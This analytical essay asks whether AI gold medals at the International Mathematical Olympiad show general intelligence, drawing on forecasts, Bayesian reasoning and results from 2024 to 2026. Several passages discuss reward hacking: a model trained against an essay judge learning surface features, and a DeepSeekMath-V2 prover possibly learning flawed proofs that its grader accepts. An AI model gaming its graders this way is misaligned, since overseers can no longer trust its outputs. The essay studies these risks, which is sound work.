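Researchers who have worked in that field disagree about how far the argument goes. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that research still slows down where models have weaker judgement or can't check themselves. A model may write far more code than a person without making the person a hundred times as productive. Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra described a future in which AI excels at whatever people turn into a benchmark or training environment but still does less well in the real world. He thought this unlikely, because models already generalise to some extent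 from reinforcement learning.

Forecasts also differ on the chance of an explosive improvement before 2029 that would leave AI more competent than any human expert. Ege Erdil put it at about 20% and Daniel Kokotajlo at more than 50%, as Patel (2026) reported in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

### Yudkowsky's version

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could cause human extinction, drew a similar conclusion from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In a statement quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he wrote that the methods should generalise to making AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". He said this unfortunately includes making AI better at making AI.

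Yudkowsky compared the proof to a private company's announcement that it had produced a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Weapons-grade uranium is about 90% enriched, so the stockpile would not be immediately deadly, but the same production line might be able to enrich it further. His concern is therefore with the training methods, and it does not depend on the model that proved the theorem being generally intelligent. He also thought this proof was harder to dismiss than earlier ones. Sceptics could say that AI had been solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it, but people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign.

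If Patel's explanation of computer use is right, Yudkowsky's category is too wide. One can definitely test whether an order was completed, yet models were still slow to learn how to place one. To belong in the category, a task would also have to be easy to repeat. Small experiments in AI research are easy to repeat, so the narrower warning about AI that improves AI still holds. For the largest training runs, which are not, the argument depends on whether judgement learned in small experiments carries over.

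### Whether anyone can define the target

Cindy Wu raised a more basic objection, which Patel answered at length. She wrote that improving on a metric involves defining it in a way that an AI cannot game. She thought most of the work of making AGI was turning vague concepts into such metrics. This is done largely through data and training environments, and she thought Patel had avoided the problem by saying that AI would automate them.

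Patel himself had described a good example of the problem in June, when he and Sanderson discussed on the Dwarkesh Podcast why models write badly even though they seem to be decent judges of writing. Patel argued that a model judge can tell a better essay from a worse one until it is given a terrible essay with all the features that good essays are supposed to have. If the judge's score is used as the reward, training will produce more essays of that kind. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

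Patel gave Wu several metrics that he thought would capture general progress. One was the loss on held-out text, which measures how well a model predicts text it did not see in training. For each word, the loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and one eighth gives 2.08, so lower is better. The others were how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen, how quickly an AI trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity, and how many open mathematical problems an AI can solve.

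Held-out loss is precise and hard to game, as long as the text stays out of the training data. But it measures only prediction, and as of 2023 OpenAI had not learned much from its forecasts of loss about what a model would be able to do. Counting solved mathematical problems is a worse measure of generality, because Patel himself describes GPT-6 as a model that solves famous problems and remains narrow. Having a system play an unfamiliar video game is the most promising measure, since it tests how efficiently the system learns, which is how Chollet defined intelligence. Developers would need a steady supply of new kinds of game, or they might end up with an AI that was only good at learning games.

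Patel argued more convincingly that a metric need not define general intelligence if the methods that improve it are general. Researchers invented the transformer to translate languages, and it turned out to be good at predicting other text and generating images. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programs, then found them useful in many other fields. These are strong examples, though people remember these methods because they spread. A method can work in many fields and still need separate training data for each one, so this argument leads back to Wu's point about data.

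Patel cited a study in which he and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared training datasets and network designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, than better designs did. The data improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter it and to generate artificial text. Machine-learning researchers do this work without being experts in other subjects, so Patel expected AI to be able to do it too.

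That answers Wu's objection as it applies to pre-training, but her objection also covered the environments in which models practise afterwards. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes how companies build an environment for a task such as a cross-border leveraged buyout, in which investors use borrowed money to buy a company in another country. The companies hire an expert to supply realistic documents and spreadsheets, the task itself and the criteria for success. Those criteria are the kind of definition Wu had in mind.

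Patel had made the same point to Greenblatt in August, citing a report that Google was paying close to $2 billion for Mechanize as evidence of what AI companies think expert data is worth. Greenblatt replied that the companies spend perhaps ten to twenty times as much on computing, and that environments had improved mostly because developers better understood which ones to build. Patel said the data could still be important despite the lower spending, comparing it to oil, which accounts for only about 1.5% of the economy even though the economy would stop without it.

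Greenblatt also suggested a way to avoid writing criteria for every occupation. Developers could train an AI in a very wide range of environments where it has to work out an unfamiliar situation and learn from feedback. It might then learn a new job, such as engineering at a chip factory, by doing it. Patel had noted in December 2025 that AI lacked this kind of learning. It would make much of the expert-designed practice unnecessary.

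Patel's reply to Wu is therefore convincing for the parts of AI research that have a definite number to improve, such as the compute needed to reach a given loss. It is less convincing as an argument that this progress would lead to general ability, because it relies on the research producing AI that can learn on the job. Even that AI would need a way to tell whether it was doing the job well. A factory can count the working chips it produces, but Patel's video editor has to judge which version of an interview people will want to watch, and neither Patel nor Greenblatt offered a way to measure this that an AI could not game.

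## What each view predicts, and how much a medal should change one's mind

The four views predict different observable results. In the table below, "soon" means within about two years of the first gold medal, because none of their proponents set a date.

| View | Which kind of system wins gold first? | Does training on mathematics alone improve other tasks? | Do mathematics scores track other scores across models? | What happens to jobs soon after gold? |
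|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad problems demand general reasoning | A general-purpose model | Yes, in many kinds of work | Closely | AI takes over a substantial share |
| Searching for proofs is like playing Go | A system that practises on huge numbers of proofs, as AlphaGo did on games | Very little | Weakly | Little changes |
| No contest can mark general intelligence | Either kind | Only on tasks close to the training | They may rise together, with no jump at gold | Gradual change continues |
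| Mathematics comes first because it is easy to check and repeat | Either kind, if it can practise at scale | A little, since most fields need their own practice | Closely for programming, weakly for work that is hard to check or repeat | Programming changes first, most other work later |

Only some of these entries are predictions that people made themselves. In the 2023 interview, Patel and Sanderson both said what they expected gold to mean for jobs, and Sanderson guessed how the winner would train. The other entries follow from the arguments, and nobody in the interview mentioned correlations between test scores.

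Any of the four views could turn out to be wrong. A gold medal for a program that can only write proofs would count against the first, and so would a general-purpose system that won gold but had little effect on most jobs. The comparison with Go would be weaker if training on mathematics alone made a model much better at drafting contracts. Sanderson's belief that there is no discrete step would be less plausible if many unrelated abilities suddenly improved at about the time of the medal. Patel's later theory would be less plausible if AI quickly learned to run businesses, which are hard to practise on, without any special training.

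Changes in employment are a poor way to choose between the views, because three of the four predict no great change soon after a gold medal. Correlated scores are also ambiguous, because larger models with more training data may improve at both mathematics and law even if neither skill helps the other. Training a model only on mathematics, then testing it on something else, would be more informative.

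### How strong a sign a medal can be

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a system has general ability, G, after it wins gold:

P(G | gold) = P(gold | G) × P(G) / [P(gold | G) × P(G) + P(gold | not G) × P(not G)]

P(G) is the prior, the probability before the contest that the system has general ability. P(gold | G) is the chance that a system with general ability wins gold, and P(gold | not G) is the chance that a system without it does. The result, P(G | gold), is the posterior, the probability that the system has general ability given that it won gold.

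Suppose, for illustration, that the prior probability of a system having general ability is 10%, and that a system with general ability has a 95% chance of winning gold. Out of 1,000 systems, 100 would have general ability, and 95 of those would win. How many of the other 900 win depends on how likely a narrow system is to win gold.

| Chance that a system without general ability wins | Winners without it | Winners with it | Posterior |
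|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 95 | 95 / 104 ≈ 91% |
| 30% | 270 | 95 | 95 / 365 ≈ 26% |
| 90% | 810 | 95 | 95 / 905 ≈ 10.5% |

Patel and Sanderson disagreed about the chance that a system without general ability wins a medal, though they could have agreed on the prior and on the 95%. In 2023 Patel argued as if that chance were close to 1%, so a medal would nearly settle the question. If the olympiad is like Go, which programs mastered without general ability, the chance may be closer to 90%, and a medal should hardly change anyone's mind.

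Failing to win a medal can be informative even when winning one is not. In the 30% case, 630 systems without general ability fail, but only five with it do, so a failure lowers the probability that a system has general ability from 10% to 0.8%. This assumes that a general system would almost always win a medal. Sanderson might not accept that assumption for every system he would call general, since he thought GPT-4 already felt general in one sense.

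One estimate that bears on the disputed number comes from an unsigned comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market about a bet between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky. The comment is evidently Christiano's, since it sets the terms for settling his own bet. He had thought a traditional theorem prover might solve the first and fourth problems, which are usually the easiest, along with geometry and some kinds of equations and inequalities. He estimated that this would be enough for gold in 10–20% of years. If that is the chance for a system without general ability, the posterior in the example is between 35% and 51%.

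As provers improved, the same medal became a weaker sign of general ability because narrow systems were more likely to win it. Just before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold if Google released its results, and thought almost all of that chance came from solutions that would show no new ability. If a narrow system has a 70% chance of gold, the posterior probability of general ability is only 13%.

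The chance also depends on the year's problems. A commenter on Christiano's 2022 post, who had served on the jury of another international contest, used the 2015 olympiad as an example. Its five easiest problems included two in geometry that a program could attack by calculation, an equation to solve in whole numbers and an equation whose unknown was a function. The commenter thought a dedicated AI might score 35 out of 42 on that paper and still be far from able to solve the sixth problem.

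### The bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky

Christiano and Yudkowsky began arguing about olympiad gold in November 2021. Christiano, who had been at the 2008 olympiad, at first put the chance of an AI winning gold by 2025 at about 4%. He then went through ten recent contests, imagining how a very impressive automated prover would have done. He thought gold was unlikely in four, difficult but possible in four, and a real possibility in two. He had underestimated how often solving four problems is enough for gold.

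In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, from February 2022, Christiano put the chance of gold in any contest from 2022 to 2025 at 8%. He kept 4% for the harder feat of solving the hardest problem in one of those contests. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%" for gold, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%.

They bet credibility, which Christiano measured in bits. One forecaster gains a bit on another by giving twice as much probability to what happens. If AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(16/8) = 1 bit. If it didn't, Christiano would gain log₂(92/84), or about an eighth of a bit, because both had expected that result. Christiano suggested that someone who trusted the two men equally should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano after a gold. He later withdrew this as a recommendation because neither of them had thought very carefully about the question.

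Christiano also wrote down how a gold medal would change his other beliefs:

- His probability of transformative AI by 2040 would rise from 25% to perhaps 40%. The term usually means AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.
- His probability of a hard takeoff, a very sudden rise in what AI can do, might go from 30% to 50%.

The first change would double his odds, from 1:3 to 2:3. By Bayes' rule, he must have thought gold was about twice as likely if transformative AI was coming by 2040 as it was otherwise. Since he gave gold an 8% chance overall, the two probabilities would be roughly 13% and 6%. This is useful evidence, but far weaker than in the case where a medal raises the probability of general ability from 10% to 91%.

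He said in advance that a silver or bronze would not change his mind at all, and that a gold without the hardest problem would change it less than a gold with it. He also thought the bet had little to do with "deep facts about intelligence" and was mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in.

After the 2025 gold medals, the prediction market on the bet resolved to "yes", and a reader reported that Christiano had confirmed the result. However, neither of the gold-winning models from OpenAI and Google solved the hardest problem, as defined by Christiano's rule. Under that rule, the hardest problem was usually the sixth, as in 2025, but it was the third if the third was combinatorics and the sixth was algebra. That exception applied in 2024, when AlphaProof solved the sixth problem but not the third. By the terms he had set in 2022, the 2025 result should therefore have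 changed Christiano's mind by less than the full amount.

He had also been wrong about what kind of system would win. He had worried mainly about a theorem prover, and thought a language model was very unlikely to solve hard combinatorics problems. Others on the Lean forum had also expected a theorem prover to win. In January 2023 Jason Rute wrote that he had once been 99% sure the first computer solutions to the IMO Grand Challenge would be formal. Minerva, a Google language model for mathematics, had lowered his estimate to 80%.

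When Google DeepMind announced a silver-level score in July 2024, a commenter in *AI achieves silver medal standard* noted that the prediction market now gave Yudkowsky a 69% chance of winning. The commenter argued that people should already move part of the way towards the conclusions Christiano had listed. Someone who did so would have had less reason to change their mind when the medal came a year later.

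### What forum users expected from an early gold

*I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* (azsantosk, May 2023) announced a bet with Michael Vassar, who had asked what it would mean if AI did not even come close. azsantosk replied that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would then seem further away, even if language models were replacing many human jobs. Such a failure would also suggest, azsantosk added, that poor search methods were holding AI back, rather than a lack of computing power. So azsantosk regarded gold as a major sign but could still imagine AI taking many jobs without winning it.

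One reply, apparently by Christiano, gave an unusually specific forecast. He said a gold medal in 2023 would make him expect transformative AI "well before 2030". (The attribution rests on another reader's response, which asked about his earlier forecast for 2040.) He thought olympiad problems were significantly easier than scientific research, but not very far from it. He would be surprised if developers could not close the gap with 1,000 to 10,000 times as much computing, or equally large improvements in algorithms, and a similar effort to build data and feedback for research tasks.

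The reader who responded remembered Christiano giving a 40% chance by 2040 if an AI won gold by 2025, and asked whether he had changed his mind. There is no answer in the thread. The two forecasts are compatible, though, because a medal in 2023 would have meant much faster progress than one in 2025.

Another commenter tried to estimate how many generations of models separate olympiad problems from transformative research. The commenter gave high-school problems a difficulty of 1, olympiad problems 100 and transformative research 100,000, and rated GPT-3 at 1 and GPT-4 at 10. If each generation continued to improve tenfold, GPT-5 would reach olympiad level and GPT-8 would reach transformative research. The commenter found the GPT-5 forecast uncomfortable and wondered whether there would be enough written examples of such hard tasks to keep up this pace.

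Others expected AI to win medals but did not think this would mean much. One argued in a 2023 comment that mathematics was "easy" because AI could practise it alone with a proof checker, so solving it would not indicate a large gain in capabilities. Patel's 2026 theory is similar, although it relies less on proof checkers. He proposed it after the medals, when he already knew that they had not transformed the economy, so he gets little credit for explaining that. The 2023 comment deserves more credit because it was made before the medals, when it could still have been proved wrong.

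### What could tell the views apart

By Bayes' rule, a result is strong evidence of general ability if a system without that ability would be unlikely to achieve it. A score alone doesn't show how unlikely that is, because it doesn't measure how much the system practised, which was Chollet's objection, or what the system can do outside the contest.

Knowing what was in the training data would help readers judge what a medal shows. One commenter on azsantosk's bet put the chance of gold by 2026 at 30–35% for an AI that had not trained on any old contest problems. Others thought this condition was ridiculous, because human contestants practise on old problems too. But one reader suspected that someone who had read every published olympiad problem would recognise at least a couple in a new contest and could solve them without much creativity.

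Besides old contest papers, language models have read research that teenage contestants would not know. Epoch AI gave the example of Problem 3 from the 2025 USAMO, an American contest in the same format. The problem was related to a research topic called Gabriel graphs. Models recognised the connection, but this was not enough to solve the problem. If it had been, a model could have earned the same marks by recalling a known result as by finding a new idea.

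A prediction made beforehand is also valuable, provided it specifies what counts as success. Christiano's terms for the bet required a company to choose its software and settings before seeing the problems. It could generate many candidate proofs, but the AI had to submit one. The company could not make a hundred full attempts and report whichever won gold. Suppose a system without general ability has a 1% chance of gold on each attempt. Over 100 independent attempts, its chance of winning at least once is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Even if a general system were certain to win, a medal reported after 100 attempts would raise the probability that the system is general from 10% to only 15%, compared with 92% for a medal won in a single attempt.

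Predictions can go wrong if they use a poor measure. Before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI gave only a 5% chance that a language model would either find a qualitatively creative solution or solve the third or sixth problem. The models from OpenAI and Google then solved the third. Taken literally, this was a 5% event, yet Epoch AI concluded that the result showed little. The third problem is usually one of the two hardest, but the American team's coach, Evan Chen, gave this one a difficulty rating of 25, compared with 50 for the sixth. Epoch AI had warned before the contest that people would need to examine the problems and solutions, so it was not simply changing its standard afterward. Its forecast would have been better if it had named a difficulty rating instead of a problem number.

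Even a fair olympiad would test only olympiad mathematics. The most direct evidence about Patel's question would come from tasks unlike anything the system had trained on, such as learning a company's accounting software from its manual. A specialised prover could not attempt this. If a general-purpose model did it well, that would support Patel's original view, particularly if the model succeeded because of its training on mathematics.

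A commenter on azsantosk's bet, who had once been good at mathematics contests and now designed games, thought it would be much easier to make a language model good at contests than at designing satisfying games, relative to how hard each is for people. azsantosk agreed that contests would be easier but thought the difference was smaller, because an AI able to win gold would have the reasoning and search that game design also needs. azsantosk thought such an AI would mostly still need enough experience and feedback from other tasks.

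## How AI systems solved the olympiad, 2024 to 2026

In July 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together scored 28 of 42 points on that year's olympiad problems, one point short of gold. They solved four problems completely and scored no points on the other two. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, and Joseph Myers, who chaired the problem selection committee, marked the proofs by the contest's rules. But the systems worked under easier conditions than the students. As Google DeepMind acknowledged, people first translated the problems into formal language by hand. The systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on others.

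AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem and AlphaProof solved the first, second and sixth. Very few students solved the sixth. It concerns functions f on the rational numbers. For every pair of rational numbers a and b, at least one of these two equations has to hold:

- f(a + f(b)) = b + f(a)
- f(b + f(a)) = a + f(b)

Contestants had to find the largest number of different values that f(r) + f(−r) can take for any such function, which is two. People usually prove this by establishing general facts about f, starting with the fact that it never gives the same output for two different inputs. Greg Burnham, who analysed the olympiad for Epoch AI (2025), found that AlphaProof had instead applied the given property repeatedly, which amounted to a long and tedious analysis of cases. None of the seven solutions in the organisers' guide for markers looked like AlphaProof's. Burnham thought this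 kind of grinding would be a dead end for most interesting mathematics.

A complete solution also needs an example to show that the answer is not one. The function f(x) = 2⌊x⌋ − x works, where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down, because f(r) + f(−r) is 0 when r is a whole number and −2 otherwise. Analysing cases does not produce an example like this, so AlphaProof must have done more than that. Gowers said it was very impressive that the program could come up with a non-obvious construction.

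The 2024 result fits the comparison with Go better than any later one. A specialised prover practised against an exact checker, trained for days on variants of the problem it was trying to solve, and found at least one proof that was very hard to read. The two problems it missed, the third and the fifth, were both in combinatorics, and Burnham saw no way to solve either through long, routine work.

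### The snail and the hidden monsters

The fifth problem of the 2024 olympiad is about a snail called Turbo, who tries to get from the top row to the bottom row of a grid with 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns. Every row except the first and last hides one monster, and no column has more than one. Turbo moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right. If he meets a monster, he goes back to the top row and starts a new attempt. The monsters stay where they are, and he remembers every square he has visited. Contestants had to find the smallest number of attempts that is always enough.

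The answer is three attempts, as it is for much smaller grids, though a trained contestant who sees 2,022 monsters may well expect it to grow with the size of the grid. The proof in *IMO 2024 Solution Notes* (Evan Chen, 2024) first shows that two attempts may not be enough. Turbo could meet a monster on the first square he enters in the second row. On his next attempt, he has to enter the third row in a different column, and could meet another monster there.

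To succeed in three attempts, Turbo spends his first walking along the second row until he finds its monster. That monster is the only one in its column, so every square below it is safe, and he only has to get underneath it. If the monster is not at the edge, he can go down past it on either side, then step sideways into the safe column. Each route has one square that could hold another monster, the one diagonally below the first. Both of these squares are in the third row, which has only one monster, so at least one route works. He tries one on his second attempt and, if necessary, the other on his third.

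If the monster is at the edge of the grid, only one of those routes exists. Turbo then moves in a staircase pattern, alternating between one square down and one across. If he meets no monster, he reaches the bottom. The diagram shows what he does if he meets one, on a grid of six rows and five columns. M marks a monster and x marks a square on his path.

```
         Second attempt        Third attempt

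row 1    .  x  .  .  .         .  x  .  .  .
row 2    M  x  x  .  .         M  x  x  .  .
row 3    .  .  x  x  .         .  .  x  .  .
row 4    .  .  .  M  .         x  x  x  M  .
row 5    .  .  .  .  .         x  .  .  .  .
row 6    .  .  .  .  .         x  .  .  .  .
```

The second monster is the only one in its row, so the squares to its left are safe. Turbo follows the staircase again to the row above, steps down just to the left of the monster, walks left to the first column and goes straight to the bottom.

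About a third of the students got full marks. Evan Chen, who helped mark the problem, recalled in his blog post *IMO 2024 and 2025* (vEnhance, 2025) that most scripts scored 0, 1 or 7. Markers gave the single point for the idea behind the easier case. They had worked out that every three-attempt strategy had to be a variation on the official one, so there was little else to give points for. The results changed the team rankings substantially.

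The snail problem is almost certainly the one that Sanderson described, without naming it, on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2026. He said that AI had failed on it, as had many very smart students and Terence Tao, and that people were angry and called it a "troll problem". As he described it, an elegant approach looks like the best possible, but contestants struggle to prove that it is because an "almost brain-dead" solution beats it. The leading systems missed only three olympiad problems in 2024 and 2025, and the snail problem is the only one of them that fits this description. The third problem of 2024 asks for a proof about a sequence and has no best solution to find, and the sixth of 2025 has an intricate answer.

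Sanderson thought the problem was hard because contestants had to escape the context of the olympiad and their years of training for it. He thought a stranger given the same puzzle in the street would probably answer it well. This slightly overestimates the stranger. The easy case may take almost no thought, but it was worth only one point out of seven, and the staircase is harder. Chen also showed that Turbo has to remember which squares were safe, not just where he met monsters.

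Sanderson suggested that AI might have an advantage here, because a developer can start many fresh copies of a model and give each a different approach. OpenAI's o4-mini-high failed all 100 times Burnham gave it the snail problem, even though it started afresh each time. However, those copies all had the same training, and Sanderson had in mind copies with deliberately different contexts.

### Gold medals in prose

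A year later, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 of 42, the minimum for gold. Both solved the first five problems and missed the sixth. They worked from the official problem statements within the students' time limit and used neither Lean nor the internet. Only six of the 630 students got full marks on the sixth problem, and 55 others got partial marks (Willison, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*).

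Google's result was official because the olympiad's own coordinators marked the proofs. OpenAI did not take part formally and hired three former medallists to mark its proofs. OpenAI's Noam Brown said the organisers had invited the company to a version of the contest in Lean about two months earlier, but it declined because it was working on reasoning in natural language, and nobody offered it a natural-language version.

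OpenAI said its methods were general, while Google described more preparation for the contest. Google gave its model, a version of Gemini Deep Think, extra reinforcement learning on theorem-proving data, a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems, and general hints on how to approach olympiad problems. Burnham had suggested before the contest that Deep Think might have trained partly on data from AlphaProof, which would mean that a general-purpose model had learned partly from a specialised prover.

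Google's Deep Think also used search, although it wrote its proofs in prose. It explored several possible solutions at once and combined them before giving an answer. AlphaProof had searched through individual proof steps, each checked by Lean, while Deep Think compared whole lines of argument and had to assess their soundness itself. This is closer to how mathematicians work, though it resembles a team of mathematicians more than a single student.

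The sixth problem, which neither model solved, is to find the fewest non-overlapping rectangular tiles, of any size, that can be placed on a 2,025-by-2,025 grid so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. The obvious approach, leaving the squares along a diagonal uncovered, takes 4,048 tiles. This diagram of a four-by-four grid shows how to use fewer. Each letter marks one tile, and the dots are uncovered squares.

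```
Gaps on the diagonal       Gaps moved
     (6 tiles)             (5 tiles)

    .  A  A  A             A  .  B  B
    B  .  C  C             A  C  C  .
    D  D  .  E             .  C  C  D
    F  F  F  .             E  E  .  D
```

Moving the gaps makes room for a square tile in the middle, with the others arranged around it like a pinwheel. An arrangement based on the same idea covers the full grid with only 2,112 tiles. Contestants then had to prove that no arrangement does better, which is even harder. No language model even found the right number. People go wrong on this problem by stopping at the simple pattern, rather than by looking for something too elaborate, as they do on the snail problem.

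### Why the 2025 problems revealed little

Before the contest, Burnham said that a medal for a language model would show that such models had become better at writing proofs, which would help mathematicians but might not matter much elsewhere. He was most interested in seeing a creative solution, because it would suggest that AI could go beyond its training data and might make breakthroughs in other fields. He gave a 60% chance that at least one language model would solve three problems, enough for bronze or silver.

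The models did better than that, but the contest didn't test what Burnham most wanted to know. His second analysis for Epoch AI used Evan Chen's difficulty ratings, where higher numbers mean harder problems.

| Problem | Subject | Rating | What the gold-medal models did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Replaced a simple geometric step with paragraphs of algebra |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Worked through a long calculation |
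| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Followed the same direct route as people |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Followed the same direct route as people |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Followed the same direct route as people |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Found no solution |

An olympiad usually has two hard problems, but the 2025 olympiad had only one, the sixth, which was exceptionally hard. It had a difficulty rating of 50, which only two other problems since 2000 had received. AI had already solved harder problems than the first five. Deep Think had solved one rated 30 from an American contest in May 2025, and AlphaProof had solved the sixth problem of the 2024 olympiad, rated 40. Problems rated somewhere between 30 and 50 would therefore have been informative, but the contest had none. Burnham's favourite olympiad problem, which AlphaProof had missed and which he thought required something like creativity, was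 rated 35. The public version of Deep Think failed to solve it all six times he tried.

Chen had another reason to think the third problem was too easy. He was marking it that year, and had to solve it before he could help write the marking scheme. He woke at five and had a complete written solution by six. He wrote on his blog that he normally considers himself lucky to solve a third or sixth problem within four and a half hours. Forty-five students tied on 35 points, the same score as the models.

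Models that were already on sale came fairly close to gold. MathArena, a group that tests AI on new contest problems, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro four attempts at each problem. In each attempt, the model wrote 32 solutions and judged them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, until one was left. That made up to 128 solutions per problem. At its best, it solved the third problem and got much of the credit for two others. A professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, reported a gold-level score from the same model with no further training, using only a procedure for prompting it and checking its work. This suggests that much of the remaining gap could be closed by generating more solutions and choosing better among them.

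Burnham credited the gold-medal models with reliability. They could submit only one solution to each problem, and their five proofs had no logical gaps. An OpenAI researcher also said that the company's model had recognised that it did not have a solution to the sixth. These abilities are useful in any field where mistakes have serious consequences. But Scientific American made a larger claim, describing the skills behind OpenAI's result as precisely those required to create AGI. It meant sustained reasoning and creativity, and the five problems gave the models little need for creativity.

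Specialised systems solved the same five problems. The AI company Harmonic produced formal proofs of all five. ByteDance's Seed-Prover, which also writes its proofs in Lean, solved four by the deadline, enough for a silver-level score, and the fifth afterwards. The 2025 contest shows that a general-purpose model could win gold, which many people had doubted, but it gives no reason to think that a system needed to be general-purpose to do so.

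### How to train on prose without a proof checker

OpenAI and Google published little about how their models had learned to write proofs that no program could check. The Chinese company DeepSeek described one method in detail in its paper on DeepSeekMath-V2, a model from November 2025. Patel cited the paper on the Dwarkesh Podcast as evidence that training without Lean can work. The method uses three language models: a prover, a grader, and a second grader that checks the first.

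The grader reads a proof, lists its faults and gives it a mark of 0, ½ or 1. DeepSeek trained it on proofs that experts had already marked, rewarding it for giving the same marks. This could teach the grader to guess marks and invent faults to justify them. Suppose an expert gives a proof ½ because one step divides by x − y without considering the case where x equals y. A grader that also gives ½, but lists a fault in a different step that is sound, would still earn the full reward.

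The second grader reads the first one's report and judges whether the faults are real and justify the mark. The first grader's reward is then its score for agreement with the expert multiplied by its score for the quality of the report.

| The first grader's report | Agreement with the expert | Quality of the report | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives ½ and points out the division | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gives ½ and objects to a sound step | 1 | 0 | 0 |
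| Gives 1 and finds no fault | ½ | 0 | 0 |

Once the grader is reliable, its marks are used as rewards to train the prover, which writes many proofs of each problem. The prover also assesses its own proofs, and gets a higher reward for reporting a fault than for claiming that a bad proof is correct. As it improves, it attempts harder problems and makes mistakes that are harder to spot. DeepSeek kept the grader up to date without hiring experts for every proof by running it many times on the same proof and keeping the reported faults that the second grader confirmed. The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 olympiad.

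The training resembles AlphaProof's, but it replaces Lean, which never accepts a false proof, with a language model grader that can. A prover trained against such a grader for long enough may learn to write flawed proofs that the grader accepts, much as Patel expected a model rewarded by a judge of essays to learn the outward features of good ones. The second grader reduces this danger, but it is also a language model and can make mistakes too.

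The advantage of this method is that it can be used where no proof checker exists. Patel assumed that AI companies already do something similar for programming, using models to judge whether code is clean as well as whether it works. The method could in principle also train a model to write legal arguments, if lawyers agreed closely enough about which ones were good. A gold medal won this way is therefore better evidence than AlphaProof's score for the claim about training methods, but not much better evidence that the winning model can already do other things.

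### Full marks in 2026

At the 2026 olympiad in Shanghai, AI reached the maximum score of 42. RedNote, the social network company known in Chinese as Xiaohongshu, was the first to announce it. Richard Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that the company's model, dots-note-3.0, was the lightest of a family of three. Huawei announced full marks for its system Celia in the same week, and ABC Color reported both results in *IA alcanza puntaje perfecto en Olimpiada Internacional de Matemáticas* (2026). Only seven of the 666 students had a perfect score.

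RedNote said its solutions had gone to the olympiad's organisers for marking, and that no large language model had previously got full marks in the official process. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) reports that companies received the problems only after the students had sat the papers, and had to return solutions by a deadline. RedNote said the rules strictly prohibited human help. Most of the doubts about the 2024 result do not apply here, since nobody rewrote the problems or allowed extra days.

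People who ran the problems themselves reported other perfect scores. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, wrote on LinkedIn that he had given them to four leading AI systems and that all four had scored 42. Three were general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company Moonshot. The fourth was AxiomProver, a specialised prover from the start-up Axiom Math. It writes its solutions in Lean, so a program had checked all six of its proofs. Axiom (2026) reported that AxiomProver had earlier solved all 12 problems from the December 2025 Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates, eight of them within the exam time.

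*DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026), by the coding-tool company Cline, reports a separate, more detailed test of eight general-purpose models, including their cost. Each model received each problem with an instruction to submit its strongest complete solution, and its only tool was the one for submitting it. Two other AI models marked the anonymized proofs, and a third settled disagreements. The threshold for gold was 29 points.

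| Model | Points | Problems with full marks | Price of best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 | 6 | $3.23 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 41 | 5 | $17.20 |
| Kimi K3 | 35 | 4 | $5.13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 30 | 3 | $0.12 |
| Median student | 16 | – | – |

Moonshot's Kimi K3 had scored 42 in Das's test but scored 35 here. Differences in the instructions, the number of attempts or the marking could explain the gap, and a score from one private test is not precise to within a few points.

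The 12-cent gold medal is the least secure of these results. Cline ran every model several times and counted its best score on each problem, but gave the price of a single run. A model that solves each of the six problems half the time will solve three on average in one run, but between five and six if it has four runs and keeps its best result on each problem. DeepSeek V4 Flash also fully solved only three problems, and reached 30 with nine points of partial credit on the others. The olympiad's markers give partial credit sparingly, so they might well have put it below 29.

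GPT-5.6 Sol's perfect score does not depend on partial credit, and Cline noted that other groups had reproduced it with different settings. It is therefore reasonable to accept that a commercial model could solve the whole paper for a few dollars. After the 2025 contest, Tao had warned against comparing such scores directly with students'. He wrote that a team that might miss bronze under the normal rules could reliably reach gold under easier ones. His warning applies more to medals than to proofs, because a proof of a hard problem is still correct if it took four attempts. The extra attempts also cost very little to run.

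### What the score leaves open

The main results since 2024 came from quite different kinds of system, and different people or programs judged them.

| Contest | System | Result | Who or what judged the proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 points | Gowers and Myers |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | 35 points | Olympiad coordinators |
| 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | 35 points | Three former medallists |
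| 2025 | Harmonic's prover | Five problems | A formal proof checker |
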